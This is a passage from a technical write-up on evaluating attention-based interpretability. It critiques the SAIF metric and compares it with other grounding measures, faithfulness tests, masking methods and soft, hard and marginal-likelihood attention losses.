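Worse, SAIF can penalise a model whose attention weights correctly reflect its uncertainty. Suppose that in every mosaic the evidence leaves one segment with a 70% chance of being the foreground and the other four with 7.5% each. A model whose weights match these probabilities never puts more than 0.7 on a segment, which is below the 0.8 threshold, so its SAIF is zero. Doubling its attention scores raises the weight on the most likely segment to 0.96. That is overconfident, since the segment is the foreground only 70% of the time, yet the model's SAIF can now be as high as 70%.

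One argument for the threshold is that a diffuse map is a poor explanation even when its highest point is in the right place. A person would learn very little from weights of 0.24 on the foreground and 0.19 on each of the other four segments. In soft attention, the weight also has a direct meaning, because it is the foreground's share of the average that the classifier receives. The argument is weaker for hard attention, where the classifier receives the whole selected segment regardless of its weight.

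Some evidence from image explanations supports the concern about diffuse maps. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) compares its method with an older one, RISE, whose maps may be good at putting their highest point on the object. It suggests that RISE's maps do significantly worse in tests that delete or restore the highlighted pixels because they are generally too diffuse.

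Confidence alone does not produce a high SAIF. If another segment scores higher than the foreground, multiplying all the scores by a positive constant leaves $a_z$ below 0.5. Multiplication also helps little when the scores are close. If the foreground has 0.52 of the attention and a single background segment has 0.48, doubling the scores raises the foreground's share only to 0.54. In *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026), for example, the raw scores in the last layer of a standard vision transformer varied widely, so the softmax concentrated the weight on a few segments. A modified version with a narrower range of scores had less peaked attention, but more of it was on the object.

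The objection still seems right about SAIF at a single threshold, because it can't separate good ranking from high confidence. Reporting FT or a threshold curve alongside it helps.

### What a threshold curve adds

A threshold curve shows SAIF at every threshold instead of only at 0.8. For the example cases, and for the same cases with doubled focus scores and unchanged answers, it includes these points:

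| Threshold for both scores | Original SAIF | SAIF with doubled focus scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 30% |

The two models score the same at a threshold of 0.5 and differ only at higher thresholds, which suggests that they differ in confidence rather than in what they find. A curve that is already low at 0.5 usually means that the model often looks in the wrong place or gives wrong answers.

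The area under the curve from 0 to 1 also gives a summary that doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. When the two thresholds are equal, a case passes if the smaller of its two scores is above the threshold, so the area is the average of the smaller score, which is 0.51 for the original ten cases. This average still favours confidence, but it changes gradually with the scores, whereas under SAIF at 0.8 a case fails whether its smaller score is 0.79 or 0.01.

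Pandey and colleagues had already plotted a curve of this kind for $a_z$ alone, to compare ten variants of their model on photo mosaics. Which method looks better in such comparisons can depend on the threshold. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) measures how many of the highlighted points in an image fall inside the object's box, and varies how much of the map counts as highlighted. Its method overtakes Guided Grad-CAM partway along the curve, and is the best of those compared only when the highlighted points include at least 67% of the map's total.

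### Related measures

No later paper appears to have reported SAIF, so the only known values are those of Vashisht and Ramaswamy. Vashisht's profile at the Wadhwani School of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence in Madras lists one paper besides the two on mosaics. That paper is about using sparse attention for Granger causality (whether one time series helps to predict another). Researchers working on photographs, video and text have developed several other measures of whether a system has the right evidence, and often whether it also has the right answer.

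| Measure | Condition on the evidence | Condition on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SAIF | Weight on the true foreground above 0.8 | Probability of the correct class above 0.8 |
| Pointing game | Highest point of the map on the object | None |
| ImageNet localisation accuracy | Overlap of at least 0.5 between predicted and true box | Right class |
| Answer-span joint accuracy (TVQA+) | Overlap of at least 0.5 between predicted and true time span | Right answer |
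| Joint exact match (HotpotQA) | Exactly the annotated sentences | Exact match with the reference answer |
| Faithful and plausible visual grounding | Same answer from the relevant objects alone, different answer from the irrelevant ones alone | None, but a finer version separates right from wrong answers |

"Overlap" here means intersection over union, which is the area or time that the prediction shares with the truth, divided by the area or time that the two cover together. For example, if one of two equal-sized boxes is shifted sideways from the other by a third of its width, their overlap is 0.5.

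#### Pointing and drawing boxes

The pointing game, introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), is the measure most similar to FT. The experimenters name an object that is in the photograph, compute a map for that object and check whether the map's highest point is on it, with a tolerance of 15 pixels. The score is the average hit rate over all object categories. By design, it does not depend on whether the network would have recognised the object unaided.

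Its chance level is much less clear than FT's $1/m$, because objects vary in size and photographers tend to centre them. Always pointing at the middle of the image scored 69.5% on one standard dataset, where the best method reached 85.1%, and 27.7% on another, where the best method reached 53.8%. *ForAug* (2025) adjusts a different measure to account for object size. It divides the object's share of the map's total importance by its share of the image area, so a uniform map scores 1. For a mosaic with equal segments, the same calculation gives $m \times a_z$, so a weight of $a_z = 0.8$ would score 4 with five segments and 16 with twenty.

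*Grad-CAM* (2016) argues that the pointing game measures only precision, because it tests maps only for classes that are in the image. Its variant computes maps for the network's five most likely classes and rejects a class if the highest value in its map is below a threshold. Rejecting a class that is absent from the image counts as a hit. The variant therefore uses some of the network's predictions, but not its confidence in the right answer.

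Localisation accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, requires both the class and the box to be right. Like SAIF, it combines the two conditions for each image, but the box has to cover the whole object, while SAIF only needs a high point on the map to touch it. This difference can reverse the ranking of two methods. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* tests two versions of its method, one of which subtracts the evidence against a class from the evidence for it. With the same network, the subtracting version scored higher in the pointing game, at 85.1% against 79.3%, but its box was wrong for 57.0% of ImageNet photographs, against 38.7% for the plain version. The subtracting version tended to highlight only the most distinctive part of the object.

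That comparison gave the methods the correct class, so it tested only the box. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) also tests boxes, but only on images that the classifier got right, so its result is more like the ratio of SAIF to accuracy than like SAIF. Both papers also need a cut-off to turn a heat map into a box, but a mosaic doesn't because its segments are already separate.

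#### Answers about video

Vashisht and Ramaswamy suggest evaluating focus on TVQA+, a dataset of questions about video clips in which annotators have marked the stretch of time that contains the evidence for each question. *TVQA+* (2019) defines answer-span joint accuracy as the share of questions for which a model gives both the right answer and an adequate time span. A version of its model that used only the video answered 52.75% of the questions correctly, but its joint accuracy was 2.76%, so only about one in nineteen of its right answers came with an adequate span.

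The choice of overlap measure also matters. On NExT-GQA, a similar dataset, *TOGA* (2025) reports the share of questions for which the model picks the right option out of five and its prediction has an intersection over prediction above 0.5. Intersection over prediction is the fraction of the predicted stretch that lies inside the true one, so a very short prediction can score perfectly. It is closer to $a_z$, the fraction of the attention that lies on the foreground. TOGA achieved 24.6%, and 21.4% on a version without answer options.

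These systems output a time span separately from the answer, so the answer may not have depended on the span, even if the span is good. Their joint measures also ignore confidence, so a lucky guess counts if it comes with a good span. The Grounded Answer Score in *EG-VQA* (2026) combines the correctness of each answer with a graded score for the evidence, avoiding another hard threshold.

#### Answers with supporting sentences

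Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, collected 113,000 questions about Wikipedia that require information from more than one document. A system must give an answer and select the sentences that support it. Joint exact match is 1 only if both are exactly right. Joint F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of what the system gave that is correct, with recall, the share of the correct material that the system gave. For the answer these are shares of words, and for the evidence they are shares of sentences. With subscripts $A$ for the answer and $S$ for the supporting sentences,

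$$P_J = P_A P_S, \qquad R_J = R_A R_S, \qquad F_{1,J} = \frac{2 P_J R_J}{P_J + R_J}$$

Suppose the answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and the evidence has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Both F1 scores are 0.67. Joint precision and joint recall are both 0.5, so joint F1 is 0.50. Multiplying the two F1 scores instead gives 0.44. *XHotpotQA* (2026) warns that the two calculations differ. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses the product and calls it "JointF1", so the two papers' joint scores are not comparable. The 2025 paper also reports how often a sufficiently correct answer comes with sufficiently correct evidence, which is the counterpart of SAIF divided by accuracy.

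FEVER, a dataset of claims to check, uses a more lenient rule. *Revealing the Importance of Semantic Retrieval for Machine Reading at Scale* (2019) explains that a system gets a point if its verdict is right and its list of up to five sentences includes all the annotated evidence. If two sentences are enough, the system can add three irrelevant ones without losing the point. Attention weights, by contrast, sum to 1, so any weight on irrelevant segments leaves less for the foreground.

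#### Changing the image to test the answer

Faithful and plausible visual grounding is the furthest from SAIF, because it doesn't use attention weights. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) developed it in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* for systems that answer questions about images. An explanation is plausible if it matches what people mark as the evidence, and faithful if it shows what the model used. They run the system on each question with all the objects in the image, with only the relevant ones and with only the irrelevant ones. A question counts as well grounded if the answer stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones.

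Suppose the question is about the colour of a woman's hat and the system answers "red". It should still answer "red" when it is given only the part of the image showing the woman and the hat, and something else when it is given only the rest of the scene. If it answers "red" all three times, it may be ignoring the image and guessing from the question.

A wrong answer can be well grounded, as when the system answers "boy" and the annotation is "man". Reich and colleagues therefore divide questions into four groups by whether the grounding is good and whether the answer is right. The group with good grounding and right answers is the nearest equivalent of SAIF's top-right cell.

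They also show why both conditions must hold for the same question. An earlier approach separately averages two falls in the answer's probability over the dataset, one with only the relevant objects, which should be small, and one with only the irrelevant objects, which should be large. For many questions, the probability given by the system they analysed fell by less than 1 percentage point with only the relevant objects. But for many of those same questions, it also fell by less than 20 points with only the irrelevant objects, as one would expect if the system were ignoring the image.

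Attention weights only partly agreed with this test. For one widely used system, the attention ranking matched the relevant objects 60.9% of the time on well-grounded questions and 26.6% of the time on the others. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), which uses the measure throughout, criticises earlier work for relying on makeshift measures of grounding without first checking that they were faithful.

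## Whether the focus map shows what drives the prediction

SAIF measures plausibility, because it compares attention weights with the segment that the experimenter knows to be the evidence. Whether the model used what the map highlights is a separate question, called faithfulness. Testing it requires changing the input or the weights and seeing whether the output changes. Vashisht and Ramaswamy make no such change when they calculate SAIF. They run the model once on each test case and read off $a_z$ and $s_y$.

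Pandey and colleagues take a high FT as a sign that the decision rests on the foreground. In mosaics it does, but accuracy already shows this, since only the foreground carries information about the label. A high FT also shows that the focus map puts its weight on the foreground, but not that the prediction depends on that weight. If a classifier can recognise a bird in an equal mixture of five pictures, it may give the same answer whether the bird's weight is 0.9 or 0.2.

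### When plausible and faithful come apart

Outside mosaics, a model can have a high SAIF even if its focus map doesn't show what drives its predictions. Suppose a network sorts photographs into "waterbird" and "landbird", and most of the waterbirds in its data are on water. Given a photograph of a waterbird on water, it puts a weight of 0.9 on the patch with the bird and gives the right class a probability of 0.95, which SAIF counts as a success. But the network's earlier layers have copied information about the water into the vector for the bird's patch, and the classifier relies on that information. If someone pastes the same bird onto a forest background, the weight stays on the bird but the answer changes to "landbird". SAIF will stay high as long as the test photographs also show waterbirds on water.

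SAIF can also be low when the map is faithful. Suppose a different network passes only a patch of water to its classifier, which predicts "waterbird" with a probability of 0.95. Since $a_z$ is 0, the image counts as a failure under SAIF. Yet the map accurately shows what the classifier used, and an auditor could see from it that the network has learned to recognise water.

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) counts a model as interpretable if its explanation identifies the factors behind its output, even when the output is wrong. SAIF, by contrast, excludes every case in which the focus map is faithful but the answer is wrong.

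### The dispute of 2019

Three papers from 2019 tested whether attention weights in text models are faithful. Jain and Wallace challenged the premise that the words with high weights are responsible for the output. If the premise is true, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different output.

Most of their models used a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so the vector for each word also contains information about the surrounding words. They compared the ranking of words by attention with a ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball. With a simpler network that processes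 each word separately, the average was about 0.65 for both.

They also searched for the weights furthest from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The pair of maps that stressed "waste" and "was" came from this search. For many texts, they found weights whose distance from the originals was close to the maximum possible, 0.69. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes. When the patient had diabetes, a few words probably indicated it, and moving the weight off them changed the output. Of their tasks, this one is the most similar to a mosaic, where a single segment determines the label.

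Serrano and Smith tested a narrower premise, that the order of the weights is the order of importance. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the model's decision changed. Without rescaling, the weighted average would shrink to a size not seen in training. In networks that attend to whole sentences, removing the highest weight changed the decision in only 9% to 14% of cases, depending on the dataset. On questions from Yahoo Answers, it changed 9.2% of decisions, compared with 1.8% when the weight removed was that of a randomly chosen sentence. Redundancy is one likely reason the decision usually stayed the same, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

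They then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared attention with a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model whose word or sentence vectors included context, the gradient ranking was the one that changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as attention was. In models whose vectors did not include context, attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

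In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept Jain and Wallace's correlations but dispute two premises behind the alternative weights. The first is that the weights can be changed independently of the network that computes them. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The second is that an explanation must be unique. Even if a second set of weights gives the same output, the original may still be *an* explanation.

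Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete second models to imitate the original's outputs while attending elsewhere. They succeeded, but the weights moved less than in the unconstrained search. For film reviews, one such model performed as well as the original, with outputs that differed by 0.014 on average and attention that differed by 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69. They also retrained the original model with eight random seeds. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied a lot from run to run, which makes the alternative weights for those patients less surprising.

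Their other test gave fixed weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this network too. The table shows its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
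| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitator that attends elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly contain information about which words matter for the label, and on three of the four tasks the imitator's weights are much worse. But a word can help predict the label even if the original network didn't rely on it, so the test is better evidence that attention highlights sensible words than that it is faithful to what the network used. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations, and that their results should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation cautious.

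The most relevant pattern for SAIF is that attention did better in models that keep the segments separate. The focus-classify model keeps them separate, so its maps are probably more faithful than those of a recurrent network or a transformer with the same SAIF.

### Removing parts of the input

Two common tests of faithfulness remove parts of the input instead of changing the weights. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024), in *IvRA*, define them as follows. Let $\hat y$ be the class that the model predicts for input $x$, let $p$ be its probability, and let $t$ be the part of the input with the highest weights. Then

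$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \text{ without } t)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid t \text{ alone})$$

A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Suppose a model predicts "bird" with a probability of 0.95. The probability falls to 0.30 without the most highly weighted segment, and to 0.90 with only that segment. Comprehensiveness is then 0.65 and sufficiency is 0.05, so the model seems to have used that segment. If the probabilities were 0.93 and 0.40 instead, the scores would be 0.02 and 0.55, and the map would look unfaithful. Neither score uses the correct label or the position of the foreground, so the tests also work on unannotated data.

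Xie and colleagues applied both tests to a transformer that classifies film reviews, and averaged the results over several sizes of $t$, from 1% to 50% of the words. Attention averaged over all layers had a comprehensiveness of 0.115 and a gradient-based method had 0.148, but the standard errors were too large to tell which was higher. When they trained the attention for comprehensiveness, its score rose to 0.323. This increase is hard to interpret because the training rewarded the model for becoming less confident when the highlighted words were missing, so it could have changed both the map and the model's behaviour.

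Plausibility and removal scores do not necessarily rise and fall together. *Sea-Net* (2026) reports both for time series. In one pair of runs, the agreement between the attention and the true stretch of data was higher without one term in the training objective (0.765 versus 0.755), but the removal score was lower (2.303 versus 2.409). The paper does not consider these differences a measurable effect, since results vary between runs.

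Removing part of the input can also fail to reveal evidence that the model used. If either of two birds is enough for the answer, removing one changes little, so comprehensiveness is near zero for each. The test has a similar problem with the model that recognised class 2 by elimination, because that model still answers class 2 when the class 2 segment is replaced with background. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds that deletion scores, which measure how fast the probability falls as the top parts are removed, favour models that use few parts of the input, whether or not their explanations are faithful.

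A more basic objection is that inputs with parts missing are unlike the training data. A classifier that has never seen a mosaic with a grey square may give an odd answer because of the square rather than because the bird is gone. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, point out that there is no reason to expect any particular output from a model on such inputs. So when the probability drops, the test can't show whether theRemoved evidence or the unfamiliar input caused it. One remedy is to retrain the classifier on inputs with parts missing, but this creates a different problem if the choice of parts reveals the label.

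### Two leaks, and a model that cuts first

Some recent models restrict what information the classifier can receive, so researchers don't have to infer it from a map afterwards. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) identify two ways information from outside the highlighted region can leak into an image model's answer.

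The simpler leak comes from soft weights. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every region contributes something to the average. The other leak occurs because image models usually apply attention to the output of many earlier layers, and by then each patch's vector contains information from the whole photograph. This happened with the waterbird above, and a weight of exactly 1 on the bird would not have prevented it. Aniraj and colleagues call applying attention this late "late masking", as opposed to early masking, which removes the unwanted patches before the classifying network processes anything.

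They compare early and late masks directly on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, using masks from a model trained to outline birds. On ordinary photographs, accuracy was 91.4% with the early mask and 90.7% with the late mask. On Waterbird200, which puts the birds on misleading backgrounds, it was 88.8% with the early mask and 74.8% with the late mask. The late mask highlighted the right region, but accuracy with it still fell by about 16 points when the background changed. Pasting birds onto new backgrounds might make any photograph harder to classify, but that can't explain most of the fall, because accuracy with the early mask fell by less than 3 points.

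Their own model has to find the region without outlines. It has two stages, with a rounding step between them:

1. A vision transformer processes the whole photograph and assigns each patch to one of several object parts or to the background. It learns this from image labels, with additional training terms that encourage coherent parts.
2. The model rounds these assignments to yes or no and merges the parts into a single mask. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training uses the rounded mask to compute the answer and the unrounded values to compute the gradient.
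3. Another vision transformer classifies the photograph from the selected patches alone. In each of its attention layers, the scores for removed patches are minus infinity, so their weights after the softmax are exactly zero.

The model looks at the whole photograph first because context helps to locate the object. The two stages train together, so the classification loss can improve the selection. The table compares the full model with a version that has no second stage and therefore uses late masking.

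| Test | Late masking | Two-stage model |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, ordinary photographs | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| Waterbird200, misleading backgrounds | 76.0% | 86.1% |
| Cats and dogs, hardest group | 75.5% | 88.6% |

In the cats-and-dogs test, most of the training photographs of dogs were taken outdoors, but all the test photographs were taken indoors. The two-stage model also did better on chest X-rays, where a visible drainage tube can indicate a collapsed lung. For the hardest group of patients, its area under the ROC curve (50% is chance) was 65.9%, compared with 48.1% for late masking.

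Of the two leaks, depth seems to matter more. When Aniraj and colleagues kept both stages but used soft masks, accuracy fell only from 86.1% to 85.7% on Waterbird200 and from 88.6% to 86.3% for the hardest group of cats and dogs. Dropping the second stage reduced accuracy far more.

A restricted classifier can still rely on the wrong evidence. When the model used eight parts in the cats-and-dogs task, one learned to select indoor objects, probably because most cats in the training data were indoors. The mask was faithful, since the classifier did receive those patches, but a person would not have marked them as evidence. Because the part was visible, Aniraj and colleagues could switch it off without retraining, which raised accuracy for the hardest group from 78.8% to 81.7%.

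The method of You and colleagues also restricts the input. It selects several groups of image patches, each covering 20% of the image, runs an existing classifier on each group separately and adds up the weighted outputs, so each group's contribution to the answer is known exactly. The method is less accurate than running the same classifier on whole images, with an error rate of 26.7% against 9.7% on a set of ImageNet photographs.

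### How a selection can give away the label

Early masking controls what the classifier receives, but the selector still receives the whole input. If the two train together, the selector can learn to predict the answer and encode it in its choice of which parts to keep. With ten handwritten digits, for example, training could produce a code in which keeping one particular pixel means "0", keeping another means "1", and so on. The classifier could then predict the digit from the kept pixel's position alone. Bai and colleagues' filler tokens worked in much the same way.

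Jethani and colleagues show that this happens in practice. They trained an existing method, L2X, to explain each digit with a single pixel, and its classifier reached 96.0% accuracy, close to the 97.8% of a model that used the whole image. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit. They also prove that selecting one feature is always enough to encode the label this way when the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes. A training objective that penalises larger selections favours this encoding.

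Jethani and colleagues tested for the code with an evaluator trained on images from which they had removed pixels at random, so there was no code to learn. Retraining a classifier on L2X's selections would not have exposed the code, because the new classifier could have learned it too. Given L2X's selected pixels, the evaluator was right 11.4% of the time, about chance for ten digits. Their own method also trains its classifier on random selections. That classifier was 93.8% accurate, and the evaluator was 86.7% accurate on the pixels the method selected.

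Selections can also leave out a feature that determines which others matter. In one example, a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's death. A selector could use the blood test to choose the scan, then pass only the scan to the classifier. The explanation would omit the test even though it affected the prediction. In artificial data with such a feature, three methods that train the selector and classifier together selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, while Jethani and colleagues' method selected it every time.

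Another way to look for a code is to predict the label from the mask alone, without the image. You et al. did this for photographs in about a thousand classes. The predictor was right 0.10% of the time with masks from their own method, which is chance, and 13.40% and 10.66% of the time with masks from two other methods. Masks can also score high without a code, since a mask that accurately covers a giraffe is shaped like a giraffe.

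*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines the problem more precisely. An explanation encodes the label if it predicts the label better than the values it displays can account for. Puli and colleagues prove that existing scores, including Jethani and colleagues' evaluator, do not always rank explanations that don't encode the label above those that do, and they propose a score that does. So the evaluator's result for L2X is strong evidence that its explanations encode the label, but a method could pass the same test and still produce explanations that encode it.

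The focus-classify model is fairly safe from this problem because it scores each segment separately, and its classifier receives the contents of the average or the selected segment but not its position. Aniraj and colleagues' second stage is more vulnerable because the arrangement of the remaining patches could carry information from the rest of the photograph. Their training terms that encourage coherent parts make an arbitrary code less likely but don't rule it out.

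### What a causal version of SAIF would need

On mosaics, SAIF could include a causal test at the cost of two extra runs per test case. Let $x'$ be the mosaic after someone replaces the foreground segment with one from a different class $y'$, and let $x''$ be the mosaic with the original foreground and newly drawn background segments. A case would count only if

$$a_z(x) > 0.8, \quad s_y(x) > 0.8, \quad s_{y'}(x') > 0.8, \quad s_y(x'') > 0.8$$

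A causal version of SAIF would also require the model's answer to change to match the foreground when the foreground changes, and to stay the same when only the background changes. Because it adds conditions, this version can never exceed ordinary SAIF. Two of the ten test cases in the earlier example counted towards SAIF. If replacing the bird with a car raised the probability of "car" to 0.96 in one of them but only to 0.40 in the other, the causal version would be 10% instead of 20%.

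These swaps avoid the objection that removal tests give the model inputs unlike its training data, such as a mosaic with a grey square or no foreground. The mosaic recipe makes the background independent of both the class and the foreground segment, so $x'$ and $x''$ are both ordinary mosaics of the kind the model trained on.

The swaps test whether the answer depends on the foreground segment, but not whether it depends on the attention weights. If a network's earlier layers copy the bird's features into every vector, all four conditions could hold even though moving the weight to a frog wouldn't change the answer. Detecting this would require keeping the mosaic the same, moving the foreground's weight to a background segment, and checking whether the probability of the right class falls. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here because the trained model might never produce such weights,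 so it seems best to report this result separately. Models that select parts of the input would also need a check for hidden codes.

The swaps are harder to make with photographs. Someone has to cut out the object and paste it onto a new background, as in Waterbird200, and a model may react to the pasted edges as well as to the new surroundings. The new backgrounds also have to break the usual link between background and label. If every waterbird moves from one lake to another, a model that relies on water will still pass the test.

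## Soft, hard and marginal-likelihood attention

So far, the focus-classify model has averaged the segments and then classified the average. The same two networks also work in two other arrangements, where the classifier receives one segment at a time. All three methods compute the attention vector in the same way but apply its weights at different points in the calculation. This affects the training loss, the amount of computation, the class probabilities used in SAIF, and how much we can infer about focus from a correct answer.

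### Three losses and three prediction rules

Let $\pi_k(v)$ be entry $k$ of $\mathrm{softmax}(g(v))$, the probability that the classification model assigns to class $k$ given the vector $v$. Each loss below is for one training example with correct class $y$.

Soft attention mixes the segments, classifies the mixture and takes the loss of that one answer:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\log \pi_y\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j x_j\Big)$$

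Hard attention classifies every segment separately, takes the loss of each answer and averages the losses by attention weight:

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \log \pi_y(x_j)$$

Marginal-likelihood attention also classifies every segment separately, but it averages the probabilities and then takes the loss of the average:

$$L_{\text{marg}} = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, \pi_y(x_j)$$

After training, each method has its own rule for predicting the class of a new input.

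| Method | Probability of class $k$ | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | $\pi_k\big(\sum_j a_j x_j\big)$ | Classify the weighted average |
| Hard | $\pi_k(x_{j^*})$, where $j^*$ has the highest focus score | Classify the top-scoring segment and ignore the others |
| Marginal-likelihood | $\sum_j a_j\, \pi_k(x_j)$ | Classify every segment and average the probabilities by weight |

Hard attention uses every segment in training but only one in prediction. Vashisht and Ramaswamy note that any of the three prediction rules can be used with a model trained on any of the losses, since the rules need only $f$ and $g$. By default, they pair each loss with its own rule.

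When attention is perfectly concentrated, one segment $x_j$ has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, so each sum reduces to a single term. All three methods then have the same loss, $-\log \pi_y(x_j)$, and the same predictions, $\pi_k(x_j)$. An untrained model is far from this case because its weights are near $1/m$.

### An example with two segments

Suppose an input has two segments with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The classifier assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9 given only the first segment and 0.1 given only the second.

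For marginal-likelihood attention, the average probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and the loss is −log 0.58, or 0.545. For hard attention, the losses are 0.105 and 2.303, and their weighted average is 0.984. Soft attention needs one more assumption, because the two probabilities don't determine what the classifier does with a mixture. If there are two classes and $g$ is linear, mixing the segments averages their log-odds using the attention weights. The log-odds are 2.197 and −2.197, so the mixture has log-odds of 0.439, a probability of 0.608 and a loss of 0.497.

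Hard attention has the highest loss here but would make the most confident prediction. It classifies only the first segment and gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.608 for soft attention and 0.58 for marginal-likelihood attention.

The prediction rule can therefore determine whether a case counts towards SAIF. If the first segment is the foreground and its weight rises to 0.85, the true-class score $s_y$ is 0.90 under the hard rule, 0.82 under the soft rule and 0.78 under the marginal-likelihood rule. With thresholds of 0.8, the case passes under the hard and soft rules but fails under the marginal-likelihood rule, although $f$, $g$ and the input are the same.

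### Latent alignment

Marginal-likelihood attention takes its name from a probabilistic model of how the label arises. An alignment links an output to the part of the input that produced it, and it is latent if the data don't include it. In a mosaic, the latent alignment is the foreground position $z$. In the model, segment $i$ is the foreground with probability $a_i$ and, if it is, the label is $k$ with probability $\pi_k(x_i)$. Summing over the possible positions gives the marginal-likelihood prediction rule, so minimising $L_{\text{marg}}$ is ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation.

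This model suits mosaics exactly. If $f$ and $g$ matched the true distributions, the marginal-likelihood rule would give the true probability of every class. The other two rules generally would not, because soft attention classifies a mixture that never occurs as a segment and hard attention does not account for uncertainty about the position.

The idea is older than neural attention. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2018) traces it to IBM's statistical translation models of the early 1990s, which had to infer which source word each translated word came from. Bahdanau and colleagues replaced the unknown alignment with a weighted average, which is soft attention. Xu and colleagues trained their captioning model with soft attention and with hard attention, which chose one of the 196 image segments for each word.

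### Which loss is larger

The hard loss is never below the marginal-likelihood loss. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which for the logarithm says that the average of the logs is at most the log of the average. To prove it here, write $p_j$ for $\pi_y(x_j)$ and $\bar p$ for the weighted average $\sum_j a_j p_j$. The logarithm curves downwards, so it lies on or below its tangent at $\bar p$:

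$$\log p_j \le \log \bar p + \frac{p_j - \bar p}{\bar p}$$

Multiply both sides by $a_j$ and add up over the segments. The weights sum to 1 and the differences $p_j - \bar p$ average to zero, which leaves

$$\sum_{j} a_j \log p_j \le \log \bar p$$

Reversing the signs gives $L_{\text{hard}} \ge L_{\text{marg}}$. The two are equal only if every segment with nonzero weight gives the correct class the same probability.

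The gap between the hard and marginal-likelihood losses has no upper limit. If the second segment in the example gave the correct class a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the marginal-likelihood loss would rise from 0.545 to 0.62, but the hard loss would rise from 0.984 to 2.83. Hard attention penalises any weight on a segment that leads to a confident wrong answer, even if another segment gives the right one.

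When the classifier is linear, $\log \pi_y(v)$ is a concave function of $v$, and the same inequality shows that $L_{\text{soft}} \le L_{\text{hard}}$. The soft and marginal-likelihood losses still have no fixed order. In the example, the soft loss is lower, at 0.497 against 0.545, but swapping the two weights gives a soft loss of 0.937 and a marginal-likelihood loss of 0.868. When the classifier is nonlinear, the soft loss can be above or below either of the others, because the classifier's output for a blend of a bird picture and a frog picture need not resemble its output for either picture alone.

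Soft attention is therefore an approximation to marginal-likelihood attention, not a bound on it. Deng and colleagues prove that the two probabilities differ by at most $c$, where $c$ is the greatest curvature of the classifier's probability as a function of the weights. A second-order Taylor expansion gives a sharper version:

$$\Big|\sum_j a_j\, \pi_y(x_j) - \pi_y\Big(\sum_j a_j x_j\Big)\Big| \le \frac{c}{2}\Big(1 - \sum_j a_j^2\Big)$$

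The last factor shrinks to zero as the weight concentrates on one segment. In the example, $c$ is about 0.93 and the factor is 0.48, so the bound allows a difference of up to 0.22. The actual difference is 0.03.

Singh and Buckley (2023), in *Attention*, describe transformer attention layers as exact averages over possible connections between words. Soft attention can still be called an approximation. The average is exact at a layer's output, which is linear in the vectors being averaged. But later layers are nonlinear, so the network's final probabilities generally differ from those it would get by trying each connection separately and averaging the answers.

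### What each method costs

All three methods run the focus model once per segment. They differ in how many times they run the classifier, which often needs more compute than the focus model.

| Method | Classifier runs per training example | Classifier runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 1 | 1 |
| Hard, exact loss | $m$ | 1 |
| Hard, one sampled segment | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal-likelihood | $m$ | $m$ |

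For a mosaic with five segments, a fivefold increase in computation is manageable. Captions are much harder because each word could come from any segment, so a five-word caption for an image with 196 segments has $196^5$ possible alignments, or about 289 billion. The sum over these alignments splits into five separate sums of 196 terms, or 980 terms in total, if the segment chosen for one word has no effect on later words, as in Deng and colleagues' translation model. It doesn't split if each choice also changes the network's state for the next word.

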